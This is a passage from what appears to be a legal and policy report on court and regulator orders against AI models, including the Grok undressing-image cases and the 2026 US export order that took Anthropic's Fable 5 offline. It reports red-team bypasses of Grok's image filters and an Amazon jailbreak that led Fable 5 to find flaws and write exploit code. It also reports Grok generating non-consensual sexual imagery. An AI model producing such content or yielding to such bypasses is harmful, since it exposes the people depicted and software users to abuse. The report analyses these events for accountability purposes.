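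The court in Rome suspended even this decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds, and ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) notes that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Italian inquiry began, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, but it had set one up in Ireland by the time the Garante decided the case.

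Italy's emergency order took effect within days, but the full decision took 19 months and then failed. An authority preparing a more drastic order, such as one to delete a model, would need to establish early which country has the power to issue it.

### South Korea's order to destroy a scoring model

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a scoring model. Apple used Alipay's scores to predict whether App Store customers would have enough money to cover their purchases. Alipay had built the model from data on users of Kakao Pay, a Korean mobile wallet.

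PIPC (2025) found that Kakao Pay sent Alipay its users' data three times between April and July 2018 so that Alipay could build the model. The 24 types of data included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and the number of recent payments. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, covering about 40 million people in all, and Alipay used the data to calculate scores and update the model. Kakao Pay had not obtained proper consent. It even sent Android users' data, and iPhone users made up less than a fifth of those who had registered Kakao Pay as a payment method.

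On 22 January 2025 the PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won. It did not fine Alipay but ordered it to destroy the model. The commission reasoned that Alipay had built the model with unlawfully transferred data, so destroying it would address the root cause of the violation. In an IAPP commentary, *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min contrasts this order with the approach of European authorities, which had so far focused on the underlying data.

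The Korean order was much easier to design than an order against a general-purpose chatbot would be. The model had only one function, which the commission objected to, so nobody had to separate a harmful part from a useful one. The data also came from a single known source.

On 11 June 2026, the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed Kakao Pay's challenge to the sanctions against it. The ruling upheld the basis for the order, but the judges did not have to decide whether the commission could make Alipay destroy a model. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the court found users had agreed to the use of their data for identification and billing, but not for calculating these scores. The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* adds that the court regarded Alipay as working for Apple, so Kakao Pay could not describe the transfer as ordinary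 outsourcing. Kakao Pay's lawyers were reportedly considering an appeal.

There is little public evidence that Alipay complied. In December 2025 the commission reviewed 108 orders and recommendations with deadlines in the first half of that year. Companies had carried out 103 of them or submitted a plan to do so, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025). The article describes what Meta, several insurers and two universities had done, but doesn't mention Alipay. An overall figure that includes plans can't show whether Alipay deleted its model.

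### Clearview AI and the limits of enforcement

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photos of faces from the public internet and sells access to a search engine for them. A police officer uploads a picture of a suspect, software turns the face into a vector called a face embedding, and the system returns photos with similar embeddings. Regulators in many countries have found this unlawful and ordered Clearview to delete their residents' data.

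| Place and year of order | Main terms | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia (2021) | Stop collecting; destroy Australians' images and face vectors within 90 days | Clearview dropped its appeal in 2023; the regulator ended its pursuit in 2024 |
| British Columbia (2021) | Stop offering the service there; make best efforts to stop collecting and to delete | A court upheld the order in December 2024 |
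| Italy (2022) | €20 million fine; stop collecting; delete | No reported payment |
| United Kingdom (2022) | £7.5 million fine; stop collecting; delete | Still in dispute over jurisdiction in December 2025 |
| Greece (2022) | €20 million fine; stop collecting; delete | No reported payment |
| France (2022) | €20 million fine; stop collecting; delete within two months | A further €5.2 million penalty in 2023 |
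| Netherlands (2024) | €30.5 million fine; stop the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more | Clearview did not object, and so lost its right to appeal |

The French case shows how little a regulator can do when a company doesn't respond. In November 2021 the CNIL told Clearview to stop collecting the data and delete what it had, but got no reply. In October 2022 it imposed the fine and threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay beyond two months. When Clearview sent no proof of compliance, the CNIL added the €5.2 million. With the Italian, Greek and Dutch fines, the EU total is about €96 million. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, accusing the company of ignoring the EU's fines and bans.

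Clearview has mainly argued that foreign regulators have no power over it. DAC Beachcroft notes that the company has no presence in the United Kingdom and no British police clients. In October 2023 a British tribunal accepted part of this argument. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal thought the GDPR could reach a foreign company that handled British residents' data as Clearview did, but that Clearview's activities were not of a kind the law covers, because its clients were foreign police and security agencies.

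The Upper Tribunal reversed that result on 6 October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), accepting three of the British regulator's four grounds. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Clearview won permission in December to go to the Court of Appeal. The regulator had issued its deletion order in May 2022. Three and a half years later, the courts were still deciding whether it had the power to do so, and had not considered whether the order was justified.

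Clearview has been more cooperative in the United States, where it has its offices and customers. In 2022 it settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union under Illinois's biometric privacy law. It agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies nationwide, to deny Illinois police and other state bodies access for five years, and to let Illinois residents block their faces from search results. When Clearview told the court in British Columbia that it could not tell which faces belonged to people in the province, the judge pointed to the steps it had accepted for Illinois.

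Still, Clearview's objection has some merit. A photo from a social network doesn't usually show where the person lives, so a company told to delete photos of Australians has to guess this from web addresses, captions and location data. If the software keeps collecting photos, it may also find a deleted face again the next day. To prevent that, Clearview has to keep a vector of the person's face and compare new photos against it, but that vector is the kind of data the person wanted erased.

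Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* describes the French and Greek orders against Clearview as requiring the deletion of biometric data. The orders targeted the stored faces, not the neural network that turns a face into a vector. Clearview could have complied fully by deleting Europeans' data from its database, without making its face recognition any less accurate.

### Copyright: files, models and outputs

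Under copyright law, a judge asks whether a model contains a copy of a work, rather than information about a person. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court in Munich decided that a model can contain such a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests.

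The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. The words existed in the model only as probabilities spread over many weights, but the court counted this as copying because a user could retrieve them with an ordinary prompt. German law allows companies to copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this exception doesn't cover a model that keeps the text. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. It prohibited OpenAI from both storing the lyrics in its models and reproducing them in answers, and refused the company's request for a six-month grace period. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

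An output filter would satisfy only half of that order. To satisfy the other half, OpenAI would have to replace the models or change their weights until they no longer contained the lyrics. The order required this result but did not specify how to achieve it.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It held that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. The facts explain some of the difference, since GEMA could show that a model reproduced its lyrics almost intact, whereas the London case did not rest on stored copies of particular photos. But the courts also disagreed about what it means for a model to contain a work, and a company that operates in both countries could be required to alter its weights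 in only one of them.

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American copyright case, required the company to destroy files but not to delete or retrain any model. Authors had sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, which American copyright law permits, but that this defence didn't cover building a permanent library from millions of pirated books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files and its copies of them, except where it had a legal duty to preserve them. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that September. It made sense that the settlement didn't cover the models, since he had ruled that the training itself was lawful.

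In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Concord and other music publishers sued in 2023 because Claude reproduced their song lyrics, and they asked for a preliminary injunction. In an agreement that Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards against such outputs and to apply them to new models and products. It may change the safeguards as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers notify Anthropic that the safeguards have failed, it must investigate and explain in writing what it will do.

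This agreement is probably the most useful precedent here for an order against a behaviour. It continues to apply when the company changes models, lets engineers improve the safeguards, and gives the people harmed a way to report failures. Its weakness is that it uses the existing safeguards as the standard. Without an agreed test and a maximum failure rate, the two sides could easily disagree about whether a change had made the safeguards materially worse.

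The publishers also asked the court to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics. Lee refused in March 2025, partly because they hadn't shown harm that money couldn't repair, and partly because the list of songs was open-ended, so Anthropic couldn't have known exactly what the order covered. In January 2026 the publishers filed a second suit, accusing Anthropic of pirating more than 20,000 works.

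### Which rulings reached the weights

Only the Korean and Munich rulings required a company to act on a model's weights. The Korean ruling required Alipay to destroy a whole model, and the Munich ruling required OpenAI to stop its models from containing nine particular texts. Italy's 2023 order limited OpenAI's use of data and led the company to cut off access for a month. The Clearview orders covered collected data, the *Bartz* settlement covered files, and the *Concord* agreement covered outputs.

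The Munich ruling comes closest to an order to remove something from a model while leaving the rest intact, but lyrics are unusually easy to identify and check. GEMA could name the nine songs, and anyone can ask the model for a verse and compare the answer with the original, although a failure to produce the verse wouldn't prove that it was gone from the weights. A regulator that ordered the removal of a hacking skill would have no such text to compare. And if the model had learned the skill from lawful data, neither data-protection nor copyright law would give the regulator grounds to order its removal.

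## Court and regulator orders against Grok's undressing images

The orders against Grok concern what a model produces when its users ask, whereas most of the data-protection and copyright orders concerned what a company had collected or what its model contained. People can use Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, through its own app, on grok.com, or inside X, where they can also send requests to the @grok account. A safeguard on one of these routes doesn't automatically cover the others.

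### Eleven days of images

Around 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for editing pictures with Grok. A user could give Grok a photo of a stranger and a short instruction to undress them, then share the result on X. The Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026), the district court that later ruled on the feature, cited an estimate by the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). CCDH analysed a sample of the images and calculated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images by 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

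These figures are extrapolations, and not every sexualised image is illegal. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, which goes further than CCDH did. Even if the figures are far too high, the number of images would still be very large. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, also cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

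### Four fixes in January

X and xAI changed Grok four times in January 2026. The Guardian and Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, later got past the new safeguards.

| Date | What the companies said they had changed | What a later test found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Stronger filters against requests for sexualised images of minors | On 9 March Offlimits obtained images that it said showed a minor; the court couldn't establish whether they were illegal |
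| 9 January | Only paying users could generate images | In March Offlimits reported success with both free and paid accounts |
| 14 January | The Grok account on X would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing | On 16 January The Guardian reported making such videos from photos of clothed people and posting them on X |
| 20 January | Stricter safeguards worldwide on images of real people in revealing clothing | On 9 March Offlimits obtained a sexualised video from a photo of a real person |

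The companies told the court that the paywall applied to the @grok account and was meant to stop people from generating images anonymously. It may have deterred some users, but it didn't change what Grok would do for subscribers. In its January announcement, X also promised geographic blocks to stop users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. These blocks depend on the user's location, which later became a problem for X in Amsterdam.

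The tests by The Guardian and Offlimits show that people could still get the images, but neither organisation set out to measure how often Grok refused. The January changes may therefore have prevented most of the abuse.

### What regulators did first

Indonesia blocked access to Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same the next day. They could act quickly because blocking a service requires no finding about how its model works. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X described its new safeguards to them. Offlimits's successful tests came more than a month later, which suggests that both governments gave up their leverage based on promises that nobody had tested thoroughly.

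California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. Such a letter warns of legal action but isn't a court order.

The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features. According to Vergnolle, X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a closely related system, so X should have included it in the reports. If X could leave it out, any platform could avoid scrutiny of a chatbot by treating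 it as a separate product.

Ireland's data-protection authority also began a GDPR investigation in February, and Britain's, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began investigating X and xAI on 3 February.

### Why Ofcom could not investigate xAI

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Its powers come from the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it interacts with only one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't generate pornography.

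The Act only partly regulates the chatbots it covers. If a chatbot creates an image without searching the internet, the Act generally covers that image only if other users can see it or it is pornographic. For pornography, the provider's duty is to check users' ages.

If someone asks Grok on X to undress a colleague in a photo and the image appears in a public post, X has a legal duty to limit its spread and take it down quickly. But if they make the same image in Grok's own app and keep it on their phone, Ofcom can't investigate xAI for producing it. It could at most investigate whether the app checks users' ages properly. Ofcom was therefore investigating X, which distributed the images, but had little power over xAI, which could change the model.

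Other parts of British law fill some of this gap. The ICO's investigation covers how xAI developed Grok and whether it had safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. Since 6 February it has also been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. But that offence mainly applies to users who request such images, and it doesn't let Ofcom make xAI change its product.

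### The evidence in Amsterdam

According to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026), Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. It wrote to the companies on 4 February demanding that they stop, but got no answer. On 19 February it asked for a hearing in summary proceedings, a fast Dutch procedure for urgent cases. The judge ruled on 26 March.

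The three defendants were xAI, which makes Grok; X Internet Unlimited Company, an Irish company that runs X in Europe; and X Corp, which runs X elsewhere. They said they shared Offlimits's aims, so the dispute was about whether their safeguards worked.

On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted the images. The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said its tests had succeeded but gave no details, and the lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. Later that day Offlimits generated new examples, including the video of a real person, and Grok never checked whether the person in the photo consented. Two days later Offlimits sent some of the examples to the companies.

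The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits's prompts and that Grok on X had refused them. The judge was not persuaded, for several reasons:

- The companies claimed that Grok could no longer generate child sexual abuse material, yet also argued that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance.
- They described safeguards on X and grok.com, but apparently none on the standalone app.
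- They hadn't tested prompts that mentioned a minor's age, because the law forbids generating such material.

That last point makes compliance hard to prove. If developers can't lawfully run the most important test, they need either a legal exemption or an indirect way to test. The judge offered neither, but held that a company can't call something impossible if it hasn't tried it.

A refusal on the second attempt is also weak evidence. A developer can block one prompt within hours of seeing it while a slightly different one still works, and image generators give varying results even for the same request. The companies had a fair reason to ask for the details, though, since engineers can't easily repair a failure they can't reproduce. A court or regulator could settle this in advance by specifying in its order who must hand over test results and when.

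Because these were urgent proceedings, Offlimits only had to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards, not prove how often Grok failed. A handful of screenshots could raise that doubt, which the companies then failed to dispel. A regulator imposing a large fine after a full investigation would probably need much more evidence.

### The legal grounds

The judge applied different law to the two kinds of image. Editing a photo of a real person involves processing personal data, so digitally undressing someone without consent breaches the GDPR. The GDPR also lets people sue a company in the country where they live, so the Dutch court could hear the undressing claims without waiting for the lead authority in Ireland. Italy's decision against OpenAI had failed on that issue.

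Child sexual abuse material can show people who don't exist, so the GDPR doesn't always apply to it. For this material, the judge relied on the general Dutch law of wrongful acts, which requires people and companies to observe unwritten standards of proper conduct. Helping users generate such material violates those standards. This ground may be a more useful precedent than the GDPR for other dangerous behaviour, because it doesn't depend on whose data the model processes. But almost everyone agrees that no legitimate user needs such images, whereas hacking skills have many legitimate uses.

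The companies argued that users make the images and that Grok is only a tool. The judge replied that xAI controls Grok's functions and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. So a court can order a developer to change a model without first deciding how to divide blame between the developer and its users. Jahangir connects this reasoning to *Russmedia*, a December 2025 judgment in which the EU's highest court held a platform jointly responsible under the GDPR for sensitive personal data in its users' posts. Unlike that platform, which only hosted the content, Grok generates it.

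### The terms of the order

The judgment prohibits xAI from generating or distributing sexual images with a function that partly or wholly undresses people who live in the Netherlands, unless they have expressly agreed. It also prohibits xAI from making, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. The two X companies may not offer Grok as part of X while it is in breach of these bans, although for X Corp this restriction covers only breaches of the undressing ban.

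The restriction on X gives the order more force than a fine alone would have. Being available on X brought Grok users and let them publish images in seconds. The judge noted that neither X company had shown that the platform did more to stop the images spreading than Grok did to stop people making them.

All three companies must confirm to Offlimits in writing that they have complied and explain how. The judgment sets no deadline for this account and doesn't say what evidence it must contain. It also gives no inspector access to Grok. The clauses for the X companies appear to contain numbering mistakes. For example, X Corp must explain how it has obeyed clause 5.4, which sets xAI's penalty, but the ban on X Corp is in clause 5.5. The intention is clear enough, but a company that wanted to delay could argue about the numbering.

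The penalty is €100,000 for each day or part of a day of breach, capped at €10 million for each of the three defendants, so Offlimits could collect at most €30 million. A company in continuous breach would reach its cap after a hundred days and owe nothing more under this order. Offlimits would then probably have to return to court for a new penalty.

The judgment sets no acceptable failure rate. Read literally, it puts xAI in breach for any day on which Grok produces a single prohibited image. The judge defended the penalty by saying that the companies would owe nothing if, as they claimed, they had made such images impossible. But the companies also say that nobody can guarantee this. If the judge and the companies are both right, xAI can be sure of complying only by withdrawing the ability to edit photos of real people, or by restricting it so tightly that undressing them is impossible.

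Nothing in the order refers to Grok's weights, so xAI could comply by filtering requests and images while leaving the model as it was.

### How a Dutch order may bind Grok everywhere

The undressing ban protects people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is. If a man in Texas uploads a photo of a woman from Utrecht and Grok produces an undressed image of her, xAI has breached the order. Blocking users in the Netherlands would not prevent this. Grok has no data on where the people in photos live, so the practical way to protect Dutch residents is to switch the function off for every user.

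Offlimits (2026) therefore described the ban as worldwide. The judge did not say so explicitly, but the order against X Corp supports that reading. X Corp doesn't run X in Europe, so banning it from offering Grok can only have an effect outside Europe. The judge explained that undressing images of Dutch residents still cause harm in the Netherlands when X Corp helps spread them abroad.

The child-abuse ban has a narrower geographic reach. When an image shows a fictional person, no Dutch resident is harmed, so the judge concluded that a Dutch court had no jurisdiction over what X Corp distributes in other countries. An order's reach can therefore depend on whom it protects.

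Clearview AI had argued that it couldn't obey national deletion orders because it didn't know where the people in its photos lived. The same lack of knowledge made the Amsterdam order against xAI broader. The cases differ because xAI could stop Grok from undressing anyone and still sell its chatbot, whereas Clearview's product is the database of faces.

xAI could in theory keep the function and verify that each person in a photo had consented, so the order doesn't strictly require a global shutdown. It may also be hard to enforce abroad. The Irish company is within easy reach of European courts, but an American court might refuse to collect a Dutch penalty from xAI or X Corp.

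### What happened after March

It is unclear whether the companies appealed, what they wrote to Offlimits, or whether Offlimits has collected any penalties, so it is hard to judge how well the order worked.

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still hosted on Grok's platform. This suggests that xAI's moderation remained poor, but it doesn't establish a breach of the Dutch order, because hosting an image doesn't prove that Grok could still generate one, and the undressing ban protects only Dutch residents.

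Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, doesn't report what those tests found. The update says X had fixed a fault that let accounts without a verified age see some pornography, though the fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case for the time being to concentrate on illegal content.

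After nine months, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have X blocked in the UK. Ofcom must first give the company a chance to respond to the evidence, which partly explains why it has been so much slower than the Dutch court.

The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, more than ten months after it began. Vergnolle sees it as a test of whether the DSA can work at all, because few kinds of content are as clearly illegal as child sexual abuse material.

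Lawsuits have continued, and three Tennessee teenagers and the city of Baltimore filed claims in March. In London, the member of parliament Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). An order covering one person would be awkward to carry out because xAI, like Clearview, would probably have to keep data on her face to block images of her. Stopping Grok from undressing anybody would be simpler and involve less personal data.

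### New bans on undressing tools

On the day of the Amsterdam ruling, the European Parliament voted by 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on undressing tools, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026). The ban became part of the AI Act and took effect on 2 December 2026. Its main provisions, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibit selling, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. They also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company risks far more than under the Dutch order.

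Almost any capable image generator might produce such a picture if someone tried hard enough, so a literal reading could ban most of them. Under the more workable test described in Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), a provider may put a system on the market if it has adequate safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. What counts as adequate is still unsettled, and the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

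A safeguards test is easier on developers than the Amsterdam order, because a company with good protections could pass it despite an occasional failure. It also applies before anyone has been harmed, whereas Offlimits could sue only after the images had spread.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new prohibition or should have enforced the laws it already had. The Amsterdam ruling gives her some support, since the judge needed only the GDPR and ordinary Dutch civil law. But that case depended on a foundation willing to sue and a large company with an office in the EU, and many undressing tools come from small or anonymous operators. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported a day after the ban took effect that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. The report shows that these sites didn't close voluntarily,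 but one day is too soon to call the ban a failure.

Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission has also demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep undressing apps from spreading on their platforms.

Minnesota passed the first US ban on AI nude images, and xAI challenged it as unconstitutional. *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that in September a federal judge left the ban in force while the case continues. The British government announced in December 2025 that it planned to outlaw tools made for undressing people. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States and the UK now require platforms to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. The EU has no fixed deadline for removing them.

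Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight members were live on the sites, and 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages that put a link to an undressing tool next to the politician's portrait or biography. The researchers want the EU ban to cover those pages and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A court can order xAI to change Grok because xAI still controls it, but no company can switch off an image generator that someone else has already downloaded.

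## The June 2026 United States order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic runs its Claude models on servers and doesn't offer them for download, so it could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within hours of receiving a government letter. This was the first time a government had forced a leading AI model offline over a hazardous capability, in this case hacking. The controls lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic improved a filter.

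### Three days on the market

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

The US government was already uneasy about who could use Anthropic's strongest models. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials had considered export controls a few weeks earlier, when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications firm access to Mythos. The officials held off after Anthropic withdrew the access.

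Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios's *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was familiar with the Mythos models because large US banks planned to use them. Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Axios's sources said the company had 90 minutes to act.

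Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. The number of people who lost access therefore depended on the company's sign-up process. A developer that checked passports could have kept the model running for Americans, including criminals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells developers to consider whether they need such checks. If developers adopt them, a similar order might cut off fewer people from a future model.

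The shutdown also hurt people trying to make software safer. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds that many allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may have been best placed to repair the safeguards.

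### How an export rule reached a chatbot

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and know-how to other countries. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls items with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

These regulations cover information as well as goods. Under their deemed-export rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if an Indian engineer without permanent US residence opens a controlled design file in a California office, the law treats the employer as having exported the file to India. Because of this rule, the June order could apply to foreigners living in the United States.

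BIS usually extends the controls by publishing a rule and inviting comments, which takes time. It can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they normally concern specific buyers, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

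Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site:

- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use an item or that someone will divert it to them.
- A section of the 2018 Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

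Lutnick warned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports. He didn't explain what had created that risk. It also isn't obvious why a risk from China and Russia called for a ban on Canadians and Britons. Commerce could argue that anyone abroad might pass on the models' answers, but that argument would also apply to much other powerful software.

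The order was fast because it required no hearing, published evidence or outside review. In the Grok case, a Dutch judge ruled about five weeks after Offlimits requested a hearing, but that ruling sets out the evidence and the reasons.

### Whether remote use is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only text crosses the border. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things that the Commerce Department might claim to control.

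| What Commerce might control | Who would lose access | How well it fits export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign staff, but not ordinary users | Best, because the weights are themselves the technology |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who seek such answers | Arguable, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including hacking tools |
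| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on US servers |

The June order extended to the last row of the table. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. The vote suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

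Commerce's best defence combines the last two rows. If Anthropic's filters can't reliably hold back dangerous answers, the only sure way to stop the company from exporting them is to stop foreigners from using the model at all. Rozenshtein concludes that a blanket ban would need a justification of this kind. The legal question then depends on how well the filters worked.

The procedure is also in dispute. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks whether the department followed the 2018 Act's steps for identifying an emerging technology, which include consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. According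 to S&P Global (2026), he said that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence, doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be a sufficient answer for the military-intelligence rule, but it is a weaker one for the emerging-technologies provision, which has its own consultation steps.

### A serious bypass or a narrow one

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety and described the export order as a reluctant last resort. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after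 a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the shutdown that the bypass was narrow. It said it had seen the technique expose a few minor, already known software flaws, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said thousands of hours of testing before the release had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

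Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail the first statement did not include. The company then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could all find the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

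These results seriously weaken the case for the order. If they are right, the bypass gave users almost no added capability on those tasks, and a Chinese intelligence agency could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

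But Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers happened to find. Officials may have worried about what the same technique could do against harder targets, where the model behind Fable 5 outperforms all the others that Anthropic tested. A gap in the safeguards of a very strong model is more dangerous than the same gap in a weak one. Anthropic says the technique reached only routine defensive work, which its classifiers block as a precaution, and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government hasn't published an assessment to compare with it.

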